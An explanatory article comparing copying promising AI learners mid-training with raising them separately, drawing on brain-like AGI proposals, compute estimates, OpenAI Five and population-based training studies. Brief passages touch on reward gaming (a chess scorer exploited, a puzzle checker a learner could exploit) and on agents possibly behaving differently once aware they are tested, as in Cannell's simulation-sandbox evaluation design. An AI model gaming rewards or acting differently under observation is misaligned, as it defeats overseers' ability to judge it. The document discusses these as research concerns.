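# Copying promising AI learners partway through their upbringing, or raising each one separately

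## What is the choice between copying a promising learner and raising separate ones?

An artificial learner is an AI system whose abilities and dispositions come mostly from long training or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its upbringing is all the experience, rewards and training settings that take it from its starting state to its finished one. Because a learner exists as data on a computer, a developer can save it partway through its upbringing, copy it, and let the copies develop separately. A developer with a fixed amount of computing can therefore use it to watch a group of young learners, copy the ones that look best and drop the weakest, or to raise every learner separately and choose among the finished ones.

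### Machines with a childhood

The choice comes up for any system that trains for a long time, but some of the people who have thought hardest about upbringing have brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. AGI is AI that can learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including ones its makers never foresaw. Brain-like AGI would do this by the same broad learning methods as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch within a lifetime. Learning from scratch covers any learning algorithm that starts with random values and any memory that starts empty. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), he calls this part of the brain the Learning Subsystem and the rest, which includes the brainstem,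 the Steering Subsystem. He thinks the Steering Subsystem supplies most of the inborn drives, such as avoiding pain and liking sweet food.

A machine on this pattern would begin with drives and almost no knowledge, and its development would depend heavily on its experience. *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) argues that a childhood would make an AI more capable. The paper separates potential intelligence, the most a system could reach in its lifetime, from realized intelligence, what it shows at a given moment. A baby has an adult's potential but has realized very little of it. According to the paper, good raising helps a system realize more of its potential, and sooner. The paper lists nine kinds of tutoring, from simplifying a task to demonstrating it, and tests most of them on small programs that had to cross a grid or solve a sliding puzzle. Tutored programs needed fewer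 practice steps to reach perfect play, though the paper offers these results as illustrations and does not claim that tutoring always helps.

A different reason concerns values. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (usually shortened to "LOVE in a simbox"), argues that a learner growing up among other agents must predict what they want in order to live with them, and so learns a model of their values. But a learner can know what others value without caring about it, and whether it comes to care depends as much on its built-in drives as on the agents around it. Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), thinks that one brain-like learning method with a thousand different reward functions could produce a thousand wildly different sets of desires.

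### What a saved state allows

A developer who keeps checkpoints can return an AI learner to an earlier point in its upbringing and try something different, whereas a parent who regrets a choice of school can't make the child six again and try another. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a learner's complete state at one moment, including the strengths of its connections, its memories, and any running tallies its learning method keeps. Training can resume from it as if it had never stopped. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company rolls its digital pets back three days because one of them has picked up a swear word, and the pets lose their memory of first rolling down a hill.

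A developer can use a checkpoint to undo a mistake or to start several learners. Each of these learners is a fork, a copy that starts from another learner's saved state and then trains on its own. Forks from the same checkpoint share every experience up to the moment of copying. After that, they may diverge because of different experiences, changes the developer makes to their training settings, or chance.

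Much of the randomness in a training run comes from the seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights (the initial connection strengths) and the order of the data. A learner is an independent lineage if it has its own random starting state and never receives another learner's weights, even if it is taught the same lessons as other learners.

A developer can stop raising a learner without deleting it. Cannell points out that storing an AGI on disk costs very little compared with running one; in 2022 he put the cheapest cloud storage for ten terabytes at roughly $100 a year. A developer who doubts an early decision can return to the saved learner, though the computing power needed to continue raising it is scarce.

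### Eight places, two designs

Suppose a developer can run eight learners at a time through an upbringing of four equal stages. We call each of the eight slots a "place".

To raise the learners separately, the developer starts eight of them from different seeds and never copies weights from one to another. At the end of stage four, the developer tests all eight adults and keeps the best.

To use copying, the developer starts with the same eight learners but compares them at the end of stages one, two and three. Each time, the developer stops the two weakest and replaces them with forks of the two strongest. After stage four, the developer again has eight adults to test and one to keep.

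Apart from the tests, both methods use the same amount of training: eight learners at a time for four stages, or thirty-two stages in total. Every adult in either group has four stages of experience. The separately raised adults had eight different childhoods, while some of the copied adults shared part of theirs. The first comparison leaves six of the original eight lines, and each later one can end two more, so the final eight descend from at most six founders and possibly only two.

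A developer who copies promising learners after stage one is betting that their ranking then helps predict their ranking after stage four. If it does, the later stages of training go to learners with better prospects. Otherwise, copying replaces learners that would have improved later with near-duplicates of learners that had no special promise. Raising each learner separately avoids that error because none is dropped before the end, but it means fully training learners that may have been plainly failing since the first stage. Engineers already use a form of copying called population-based training, which also changes each copy's training settings so that it doesn't just repeat its parent.

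The choice depends on whether "best" refers to ability or adult character. Ability is what a learner can do, such as winning games or solving problems. Adult character is the set of lasting dispositions in a finished learner, such as honesty or care for others. Most of the evidence on copying and separate raising concerns ability, because games have scores and tests have answer keys. What Bieger and colleagues call realized intelligence is also ability, so a learner could be well raised in their sense and still be thoroughly selfish.

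A convenient score can mislead even as a measure of ability. Bieger and colleagues give the example of a chess player who earns points for captures and passes up a certain win because a longer game offers more pieces to take. Character is even harder to judge in young learners. Byrnes observes that learners with very different desires might act alike for a while because of instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with skills and resources, so learners with different goals have reason to acquire those first. An early test of conduct may therefore show little difference between them.

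### Cannell's simulated worlds

The proposal "LOVE in a simbox" applies these questions to brain-like AGI. Cannell starts from the engineering premise that nobody should first test a powerful machine in the real world. His simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed simulated world where agents grow up, cooperate, compete and face choices that reveal whether they care about one another.

Cannell's agents begin selfish by design. A newborn learner in a complicated world gets too little reward to learn much from, so he gives it a drive for empowerment, roughly the urge to keep its options open and gain control over what happens later. This drive leads the agent to explore, acquire skills and build models of the agents around it. Cannell then wants to connect the agent's own motives to its model of what is good for others, using a method he calls correlation-guided proxy matching, which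 he thinks evolution used. In this method, a crude inborn detector, like the one that draws babies to anything face-shaped, fires at the same moments as a much better detector that the brain has since learned, and this correlation determines where the old circuit connects. If this works, the agent finishes its upbringing as an altruist. He admits that the timing is tricky, because an agent that becomes altruistic too soon may learn badly or understand others poorly, and one that does so too late may be selfish and already powerful.

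The worlds are low-technology places, usually fantasies, where magic replaces engineering and nobody has the concept of a computer or a simulation. Cannell would also keep out religions that promise a reward after death for good behaviour. An agent with that belief would have a selfish reason to be kind, so an observer could not tell how it would behave without that reason.

Designers steer the agents into situations where one agent's choice greatly affects the others. Random panels of human judges then score that agent's alignment, by which Cannell means how far it pushes the world in the direction the others would have pushed it if they could. The judges can inspect the agents' minds, past thoughts and actions. The developer pools the scores and trains narrow AI helpers to predict them, to scale up the judging. The agents do not know about any of this and never receive the scores as reward,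 so they should have no reason to perform for the judges. The most promising agents go on to a final test, in which the winner of a world must choose between dying to resurrect and empower everyone else and ruling forever to their detriment. Cannell would then let the other agents choose which winner's world to come back to.

Writers disagree about how far a developer can trust such scores. According to *Blog post review* (2022), on the blog Bayesian Investor, a simulated village would be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but a bigger simulation would be needed to show how an agent treats outsiders. Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea and wants preparations to begin now, but he would use it as an extra safeguard alongside other reasons to expect good behaviour. The simulated worlds differ from reality by design, and training that yields kind agents in a world without computers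 might yield unkind ones in a world that has them. Cannell replies that people born in 2000 know far more than people born two thousand years earlier, with little consequence for human alignment, and that any useful mechanism should survive such a mild change. This is a fair answer about knowledge in general, but it is less convincing about an agent's discovery that minds like its own are software that people test, because human history has no parallel for that.

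Byrnes worries most about developers who tinker with trained agents until the simbox results look good, without a theory of why the agents should turn out well. Copying whichever agents score highest is close to doing this. If the score is wrong, a developer who copies agents acts on the error at every comparison, while one who raises them separately acts on it only once.

Cannell would copy whole worlds. Memory is scarce on the chips that would run such agents, so he would have many of them share most of their stored knowledge, and would run several worlds side by side. A manager would prune ineffective worlds to free capacity, branch effective ones, and sometimes merge worlds that have converged. This resembles the copying design, but with whole societies in the eight places instead of single learners. Merging is a sensible addition, since copying produces duplicates. Cannell notes that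 agents that share too much become a hivemind and leave most possible minds unexplored. The Bayesian Investor review expects severe practical trouble in reconciling shared minds with the need to test diverse instincts.

Cannell uses "effective" to mean useful as a test. A world with nobody left alive in it is worth little. A world is valuable if its agents learn well and move quickly towards the final choice, whether or not they are kind. The simboxes test architectures, the designs from which agents grow, more than particular agents, so breeding an outstanding individual is not his main aim. He does not propose copying individual agents because their altruism scores are high, and he gives a reason to avoid doing so.

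The reason is that he expects alignment scores to fluctuate, especially early in development. "Even the most altruistic adults may have evolved from formerly selfish children," he writes, adding that we are right not to blame them for it, let alone cull them. He bases this on his agents' design and a common observation about people, without measurements. Still, it is hard to dispute for agents of his design, because if their upbringing is supposed to take them from selfishness to altruism, a healthy learner should score low on altruism in stage one. He asks for many evaluations so that developers could work out how alignment changes as agents scale up.

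If eight such agents fill the eight places and the developer copies the most altruistic ones at the end of stage one, the forks will tend to come from agents that turned altruistic early, which by Cannell's account risk learning badly. If the developer instead copies the agents that have made the most progress in learning, as Cannell's manager of worlds would, the forks will come from agents whose selfish drive is working well but who have not yet changed motive. Raising all eight separately avoids both errors, but the developer must then pay to raise every one of them to the age when it is clear whether the change has happened.

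## How much computing does each design need?

The two designs in the eight-place example need the same amount of computing for training. Copying saves computing only if fewer learners run during some part of the upbringing.

Let C be the computing needed for one full upbringing. Raising N independent lineages to adulthood costs NC. Suppose the developer instead raises M learners through a fraction f of the upbringing, picks the best, and continues with N copies. The first part costs MfC and the second N(1 − f)C, so the total is

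[Mf + N(1 − f)]C.

This saves (N − M)fC compared with NC. The saving is positive only if M is smaller than N, and it is larger when the developer copies later. If M equals N, the total is the same, but the computing goes to different learners. If M is larger than N, copying takes more computing, so a developer with a fixed amount gets a wider choice of young learners but raises fewer adults. With the computing needed for eight full upbringings, a developer could raise sixteen learners through the first third and continue with four.

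### A thirty-year upbringing

For a brain-like learner, one rough value for C is the "lifetime anchor" from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who called her numbers "very much in flux". The anchor is the computing needed to simulate a human brain from birth to age 30. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) takes 10²⁴ operations. The thirty years are time as the simulated brain experiences it, so a simulation running at ten times normal speed would finish in three years.

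The figure per second comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough, considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and sees a chance below 10% that the task needs more than 10²¹. Across the plausible range alone, a thirty-year upbringing would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations.

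Cotra multiplied 10²⁴ by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and ruled out very low values. Her median was about 10²⁸, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, argues that the factor should be well below one for a brain-like learner, because Carlsmith's estimate already converts neurons into computer operations and a further penalty would count the same inefficiency twice. He adds that a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly instead of simulating neurons, much as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it could simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. This argument depends on somebody having first worked out the brain's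 method, which Byrnes assumes for the sake of discussion.

All this uncertainty is about C, so it does not affect the ratios between designs. With C at 10²⁴ and eight adults at the end, the costs are:

| Design | Years in common | Years apart, per adult | Total years of training | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate upbringings | 0 | 30 | 240 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| One learner forked eight ways at age 10 | 10 | 20 | 170 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
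| One learner forked eight ways at age 24 | 24 | 6 | 72 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The late fork needs less computing because it provides much less separate experience. All eight adults share the same first 24 years, including anything that went wrong in them, and have only six years in which to diverge. The developer also raised only one ancestor, so it had no others to choose from. The same amount of computing would be enough to raise two independent lineages, with some left over. Experiments are needed to measure how far late forks diverge.

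C affects whether anyone can afford to raise eight adults. Cotra estimated that 10²⁴ operations cost about $10 million in 2019. If one upbringing took that many, the three designs would have cost roughly $80 million, $57 million and $24 million. At the same prices, a single upbringing of 10²⁸ operations would have cost $100 billion. Byrnes guesses that one or two full-length runs, along with many smaller studies, might be enough to get a working system. He expects that developers could often salvage a partly trained learner instead of starting again.

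### Training a common beginning once

Engineers already save computing this way when they search for good hyperparameters, the training settings that a developer chooses, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. A search can involve hundreds of runs with different schedules of settings, and many of those schedules begin alike. *Hippo* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that finds the shared beginnings, trains each one once, and starts the different continuations from its checkpoint. The plan is called a stage tree because it branches wherever the settings first differ. In one example, four runs all start with 100 steps at the same learning rate, so the system trains those steps once instead of four times.

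The merge rate measures the possible saving. It is the total number of training steps in all the runs divided by the number left after removing duplicates. Forking at age 10 has a merge rate of 240/170, or 1.4, and forking at age 24 has one of 3.3. In two searches that trained every run to the end, the merge rates were 3.14 and 2.05, and Ray Tune, a standard tool, used 3.15 and 2.07 times as many chip-hours as Hippo. In a search that stopped weak runs early, Ray Tune used 4.81 times as many, well above the merge rate of 2.45, probably because the stopped runs had done little beyond the early steps they shared with other runs.

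Copying a learner saves this computing without losing information only if the separate runs would have been identical up to the split, including their random seeds. A developer who wants to compare eight kinds of schooling for teenagers can sensibly raise one learner through childhood and copy it for each kind. But finding out how much childhoods vary requires raising several learners separately from the start.

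### Time, storage and tests

Forking doesn't make a learner grow up sooner, since every adult still needs thirty subjective years in sequence. Byrnes suggests those years might take 140 days. He scales up from AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program that used about 10²³ operations in 14 days. The estimate depends on a brain-like learner's work dividing among chips as well as AlphaStar's did. At that pace, a learner would reach age 10 on day 47 and age 24 on day 112.

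With enough chips to train eight learners at once, all three designs in the table finish on day 140. The two forking designs leave seven eighths of the chips free until the split, which helps only if the developer has other work for them. With chips for one learner at a time, the separate upbringings would take 1,120 days, the fork at age 10 about 793, and the fork at age 24 336. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) reports that population-based training also takes no longer than a single run, because the learners train side by side and copy one another as they go. Methods that wait for one run to finish before planning the next take several times as long.

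Storing many checkpoints adds little to the cost. At Cannell's price for cloud storage, keeping a ten-terabyte checkpoint from every year of eight separate upbringings would cost about $24,000 a year. In practice, though, Shin and colleagues had to add the learner's place in the shuffled training data to each checkpoint so that training could resume from the right point. They also found that assigning stages to machines one at a time wasted a lot of time on switching, so Hippo gives each machine a long chain of stages.

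Tests can use more computing. In the eight-place example, separate raising needs eight tests and copying needs thirty-two. The difference hardly matters if the test is a quick exam. But if a proper test of character took a subjective year in a specially built world, the 24 extra tests would use 0.8C, a tenth of the computing used for all the training, and any human judges would have to be paid as well.

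### Memory

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out memory and how fast a computer can move data, and Cannell expects these to be the tighter limits. In 2022 a high-end graphics chip could do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each number it fetches about a thousand times. A single agent uses each connection strength too few times for that, but if many agents have the same connection strengths, the chip can fetch a value once and use it for all of them.

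Chip memory is also limited. Cannell estimates that the connections of a brain-sized learner would fill about ten terabytes, nearly a thousand times what one chip can hold, while each agent's momentary activity would add only 10 to 100 gigabytes. By these figures, eight agents would need more than 80 terabytes if each had its own connections, but less than 11 if they shared one set. He thinks a cluster of 1,000 chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or faster, but only if they share the great majority of their skills, concepts and memories.

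Copying may therefore take less computing even when M equals N and the formula gives no saving. The saving shrinks as the copies grow apart, because each fork trains on its own and the developer has to store and fetch the changes. A developer could avoid this by letting all the copies update one common set of connections. Cannell notes that a hundred such clones, living in a hundred worlds, would learn almost a hundred times faster than expected. But they would then be more like one learner with a hundred bodies than a hundred candidates to choose from. Independent lineages probably save the least. Cannell observes that the same idea corresponds to very different physical connections in different people's brains, although he hopes software could compress away most of that difference.

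### OpenAI Five and Rerun

So far the upbringing has followed a fixed plan. In a long project, though, developers improve their methods as they go, and after each improvement they must decide whether to adapt the old learner or start a new one. OpenAI faced this decision about every two weeks while building OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single lineage that trained from June 2018 to April 2019. It learned by playing against itself, for about 45,000 years of game time by OpenAI's count. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

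During those ten months the team enlarged the network and gave it new information and new actions, while the game's publisher kept changing the rules. The team kept training the same learner through these changes by using techniques they call surgery. When they added a new input, they set its connections to zero so that the network played exactly as before. Further training could then strengthen those connections if the input proved useful. When they doubled the size of the main layer, they could not preserve the network's behaviour exactly, so they filled the new connections with random values too small to harm its play. They tried to phase in new actions gradually, allowing them in none of the practice games at first and eventually in all of them. They performed more than twenty successful surgeries and many failed ones. One change of game version came eight days before the match with OG,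 which was far too late to train a new learner from scratch.

After the match, the team trained a new learner, Rerun, from random weights, using the final network design and the final version of the game throughout its training. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing by the time it beat OG. Rerun used about 150, a fifth as much, over two months. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

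OpenAI got some use out of the other four fifths, because training OpenAI Five taught the team which settings to give Rerun. Berner and colleagues calculate that starting again after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though the team would probably have made fewer changes. If each fresh start had used as much computing as Rerun, twenty would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used. These figures cover only the chips that adjusted the network's weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Most of the rest went on playing the practice games, so a realistic value of C has to include the computing needed to run the learner's world.

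The old lineage's skill levelled off below what the fresh learner reached. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, because there was only one run on each side, and Rerun had the larger network from the start and a simpler schedule of settings. But the team found harmful leftovers in OpenAI Five. Surgery could not easily remove parts of the network, so OpenAI Five still had obsolete inputs stuck at constant values. Another leftover was a block of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. When a team member set them all to zero, the program won about 55% of its games against the version from before the change. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because it raised the win rate without much changing the reward that guided learning.

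The old lineage's history also seems to have helped it in one respect. Rerun got worse when it began using Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that an enemy can then pick up. It resumed improving when the team banned the item. OpenAI Five had encountered the Rapier only after the team switched its heroes from partly individual to fully shared rewards, and the team suspects that this order protected it.

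A developer who compared Rerun with OpenAI Five in the first couple of weeks and copied the stronger one would have replaced Rerun with a copy of OpenAI Five. Rerun's skill rating was 210 on day 13 and 258 by day 42, on a scale where a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games.

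## How does population-based training copy learners, and does it beat separate training?

The standard method for copying learners partway through training is population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017 to find good hyperparameters. A developer who does not know the right learning rate can train a group of learners, called a population, at the same time with a different rate for each. During training, the weaker learners copy the stronger ones. The method is usually compared with random search, which gives every learner its own random settings, trains each one without copying and keeps the best at the end. Random search raises learners separately, though with a different recipe for each, so these comparisons bear directly on the choice in the eight-place example.

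### One turn of the loop

Each learner starts with its own random weights and settings. It then goes round the same loop until the training time runs out.

1. The learner trains for a while with its current settings, in the ordinary way.
2. A program evaluates it. The score can be anything the developer cares about, even something that training cannot improve directly, such as the quality of a whole translation.
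3. The program checks whether the learner is ready for a comparison, which means that it has trained long enough since its last change for the change to show. In the game experiments this took between one and ten million steps of play, and in translation 2,000 updates of the weights.
4. In the exploit step, a learner that is doing badly gives up its own weights and settings and takes over those of a better one.
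5. In the explore step, the program alters the settings that the learner has just copied, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several versions of the exploit step. One ranks the whole population, and any learner in the bottom fifth copies a random member of the top fifth. Another compares a learner with a randomly chosen one over their last ten episodes (complete plays of a game). The first learner copies the second only if the second has a higher average reward and a t-test, a standard statistical check, finds the difference too large to put down to chance. This partly protects a good learner that has just had a few bad games.

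In the explore step, the program usually multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and sometimes draws a new value from the original range instead. A learning rate of 0.001 might become 0.0008 or 0.0012. These changes compound over a long run, so ten increases in a row multiply the rate by about six, and ten cuts reduce it to about a ninth. A surviving line of learners therefore passes through a schedule of settings that nobody planned.

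Each learner reads the latest scores and checkpoints from shared storage whenever it is ready, without waiting for the others, whereas in the eight-place example all the learners stop at the end of each stage. The example also replaces slightly more of them at each comparison, a quarter rather than a fifth.

### A problem with two learners

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem small enough to work by hand. A learner consists of two numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, and its true score is

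Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²).

The best possible score is 1.2, when both numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, are zero. The developer can see the score but does not know its formula, so the learner must train on a substitute, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are its settings. Two learners start at (0.9, 0.9), where the true score is −0.42. Learner A has the settings (1, 0) and learner B has (0, 1).

If the developer trains them separately, A reduces θ₀ to zero but leaves θ₁ unchanged, so it ends with a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. B reduces θ₁ to zero but leaves θ₀ unchanged, and gets stuck at the same score.

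With copying, the weaker learner takes over the stronger one's position after every four training steps. We assume for illustration that four steps halve whichever number a learner is working on. After the first four, A is at (0.45, 0.9) and B is at (0.9, 0.45). Both score 0.19, so we let B copy A's position. B then works on θ₁ and reaches (0.45, 0.45), scoring 0.80, while A continues from its own position and scores 0.34. A then copies B, and after twelve steps both score 0.95, far above anything they could have reached separately. In the paper's own run, the pair reached the optimum of 1.2.

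Copying positions accounted for most of this improvement, and changing the settings added only a little. That is possible only if a learner keeps its own settings when it copies. If B had also copied A's settings and left them unchanged, the two would have become identical and neither would ever have adjusted θ₁.

The problem suits copying very well because each learner is good at exactly what the other neglects, so a copy can build on its parent's work. The score is also exact, and a higher score halfway through always means real progress towards the end. Neither may be true of a long training run. A single learner with the settings (1, 1) would have reached 1.2 without copying, so copying here makes up for not knowing the right settings. Something similar happens in the larger experiments.

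### The results of 2017

In the main experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the best learner from a linked population with the best of an equal number of learners trained separately for the same number of steps. The game scores below are percentages of human performance, averaged over several games or levels. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and the Inception score rates the quality and variety of generated images.

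| Task | Learners | Best separate learner | Best with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 small tasks | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| English to German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The learners in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, but the pattern is still informative. Copying helped most in games, where one learner can stumble on a good strategy early and copying then spreads it to the others. The gain was small in translation, where researchers had already refined the separate learners' settings extensively, both by hand and by automatic search. Population-based training found a learning-rate schedule that looked very much like the one people had designed.

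The benefit of copying depended heavily on the number of learners. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, copying raised the best score from 6,506 to 9,001 with eighty learners. With ten, the score was 5,509 with copying and 5,635 without. On Amidar, another of the four games, ten linked learners also did worse than ten separate ones, though the paper repeated each condition only three times and these differences are within the noise. In the two runs whose family trees the paper shows, all the final learners descended from a single starting learner. The paper recommends a population of at least twenty to forty, because a small one can run out of variety and get stuck. A developer with room for eight learners is therefore below the size at which the original method was reliable.

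### Copying weights and copying settings

A strong learner passes on both its weights and its settings. To separate their effects, Jaderberg and colleagues trained populations of twenty learners on four levels of DeepMind Lab. In one version, the learners copied and altered settings but kept their own weights, while in another they copied weights but kept their own settings throughout. The figures are game scores, so they can be compared only within a row.

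| Level | Separate | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and settings beat separate training on all four levels. Copying weights alone beat it on two, and copying settings alone on one. The paper describes copying weights alone as giving some improvement, but it clearly hurt performance on the other two levels. A likely reason is that a learner with bad settings can inherit good weights and then spoil them. When only settings are copied, those that suit an advanced learner may not suit one that is still struggling.

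In another of the paper's experiments, learners trained from the beginning with the population's final settings. They did worse than learners trained with the full method, so some of the method's benefit came from changing the settings as the learners developed.

### Eight language models

The closest current test, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026), compared eight linked learners with eight separate ones. All were language models that practised on problems whose answers a program can check, and they earned a reward for each correct answer. Each learner ran on four Nvidia B200 chips for 66 hours, or 2,112 chip-hours for each group of eight.

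All the learners in this experiment, including the separate ones, began as copies of one finished language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained only a small set of added weights. The experiment therefore compares copies that keep exchanging weights with copies that don't. It covers only the last phase of training and leaves out any differences that training each learner separately from the start would have produced.

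The copying rules are more cautious than those of 2017. When a linked learner finishes a test, a program compares its score with the scores its peers had reached after the same running time. The top three of the eight carry on unchanged, and so do the three in the middle. For the bottom two, the outcome depends on how far they are behind the leader:

- Replace: if the gap is more than 5% of the leader's score, and also more than one standard deviation of the group's scores, the learner copies a stronger one.
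- Perturb: if the gap is smaller than that but still more than 2% of the leader's score, and more than a tenth of a standard deviation, the learner keeps its weights and changes some of its settings.
- Keep: if the gap is smaller still, nothing happens.

Suppose the leader is at 78% and the standard deviation is two points. A learner in the bottom two would copy if it scored 73%, change its settings if it scored 76%, and continue unchanged if it scored 77%. The caution makes sense because the tests are short. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, each test had 229 puzzles, attempted twice, so chance alone can move a score by two or three points.

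A learner that copies picks a donor at random from the top three learners and up to ten older checkpoints that did at least as well as the current leader. It copies the donor's weights and the training method's running tallies. For each setting, it has an equal chance of keeping its own value or taking the donor's, and the program then changes about a fifth of the settings. In the main Enigmata run, the eight learners copied a donor 82 times in total.

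Xu and colleagues also had to repair the puzzles. The original checking program for magic squares rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers, and the one for a number puzzle accepted forbidden operations, which a learner could exploit. Separate learners would have trained on these errors too, but in a linked population the errors would also have influenced which learners were copied.

### The average, the best and the worst

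On Enigmata, Xu and colleagues tested two sets of starting settings. They had carefully tuned one by hand. The other was plausible but poor, and included a learning rate twice as high. They also ran a version in which learners copied one another but never changed their settings. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Best" and "worst" are the learners with the highest and lowest scores on the validation puzzles, because a developer would use those scores to choose a learner.

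| Starting settings | Design | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Separate | 75.40 | 78.00 | 73.03 |
| Tuned | Copying, settings fixed | 77.73 | 77.76 | 77.54 |
| Tuned | Full method | 77.59 | 78.12 | 77.03 |
| Poor | Separate | 40.87 | 45.86 | 26.70 |
| Poor | Copying, settings fixed | 70.07 | 70.47 | 69.68 |
| Poor | Full method | 76.40 | 76.74 | 75.79 |

With tuned settings, the full method raised the average by 2.2 points and the worst learner by 4.0, but the best by only 0.1. A developer who planned to keep only the best of the eight learners would have gained almost nothing. The separate learners varied more, with the best 2.6 points above their average. The best linked learner was only half a point above its group's average, because copying had replaced the weaker learners with descendants of the stronger ones.

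The results were very different when the learners started with poor settings. The separate learners' performance improved at first and then collapsed, while copying kept all eight learners above 69%. Changing the settings during training added about six more points, because it let the population move away from its poor starting values. The learning rate, for example, ended at about a quarter of its initial value. With both copying and changes to the settings, the population came within two points of one that had started from carefully tuned settings.

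This fits the 2017 results. The separate learners in those game experiments had random settings, so many were bound to have bad ones, and copying helped even the best. In translation, where the settings were already good, copying helped much less. Copying seems to help most when a developer doesn't yet know how to train the learner.

The best learner gains more on other tasks. Nemotron is a mixture of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following problems. In AppWorld, a model carries out everyday errands by writing code that operates simulated apps. It has a normal set of tests and a harder "challenge" set. Xu and colleagues added a control here, a separate group that began with the same varied settings as the linked group but never copied or changed anything afterwards.

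| Task | Design | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Separate, same settings | 49.28 | 56.81 | 44.48 |
| Nemotron | Separate, varied settings | 45.89 | 60.01 | 36.69 |
| Nemotron | Full method | 60.57 | 62.03 | 60.85 |
| AppWorld, normal | Separate, same settings | 76.99 | 78.47 | 65.08 |
| AppWorld, normal | Separate, varied settings | 75.61 | 72.77 | 66.67 |
| AppWorld, normal | Full method | 84.73 | 86.90 | 80.44 |
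| AppWorld, challenge | Separate, same settings | 56.83 | 68.35 | 42.09 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Separate, varied settings | 52.69 | 51.14 | 47.91 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Full method | 63.18 | 64.24 | 67.15 |

Copying raised the average score and the worst learner's score every time, often by more than ten points. Its effect on the best learner's score ranged from a gain of eight points on the normal AppWorld tests to a loss of four on the challenge tests. Among the linked learners, the one with the lowest validation score did better on the challenge tests than the one with the highest, so the validation score was no help in choosing among them.

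The higher floor is useful in itself when a developer wants all eight trained learners or has no good way to tell which one is best. On Nemotron, choosing the wrong learner from the separate group with varied settings could lose more than twenty points, while in the linked group the choice hardly mattered.

Copying itself was responsible for much of the gain. In another Nemotron group, weak learners changed their settings during training but never copied another learner's weights, and they averaged 52.19. Xu and colleagues also combined the linked population's final settings into one recipe and used it to train eight new learners from the base model. These beat the original separate group but fell short of the linked one. In contrast, OpenAI's Rerun, also a fresh learner, overtook the old lineage whose lessons it used. But Rerun kept training until it was well ahead, whereas the new Nemotron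 learners had the same 66 hours as the other learners.

### Weak points in the comparison

Xu and colleagues ran one linked population for nearly every condition. Separate learners vary independently, at least after they split, but linked learners keep inheriting from one another, so eight of them are closer to one independent sample than to eight. The close agreement among linked learners is therefore weak evidence of how a second population would turn out.

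The one full repeat, on Nemotron with a new seed, produced a similar average score, 59.76 compared with 60.57 the first time. Its best learner scored 60.06, only 0.05 points above the best of the eight separate learners with varied settings. On this evidence, a developer who wanted a single strong learner for Nemotron could have done about as well by training eight separately with varied settings.

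Some of the linked group's advantage also came from adjusting the temperature used in testing, which controls how random a model's answers are. The full method could change this setting, while the separate learners kept theirs fixed. When Xu and colleagues fixed it for the linked learners as well, their average score fell to 58.60 and their best to 59.41. The average is still far ahead of the separate groups, but the best score is no longer far ahead.

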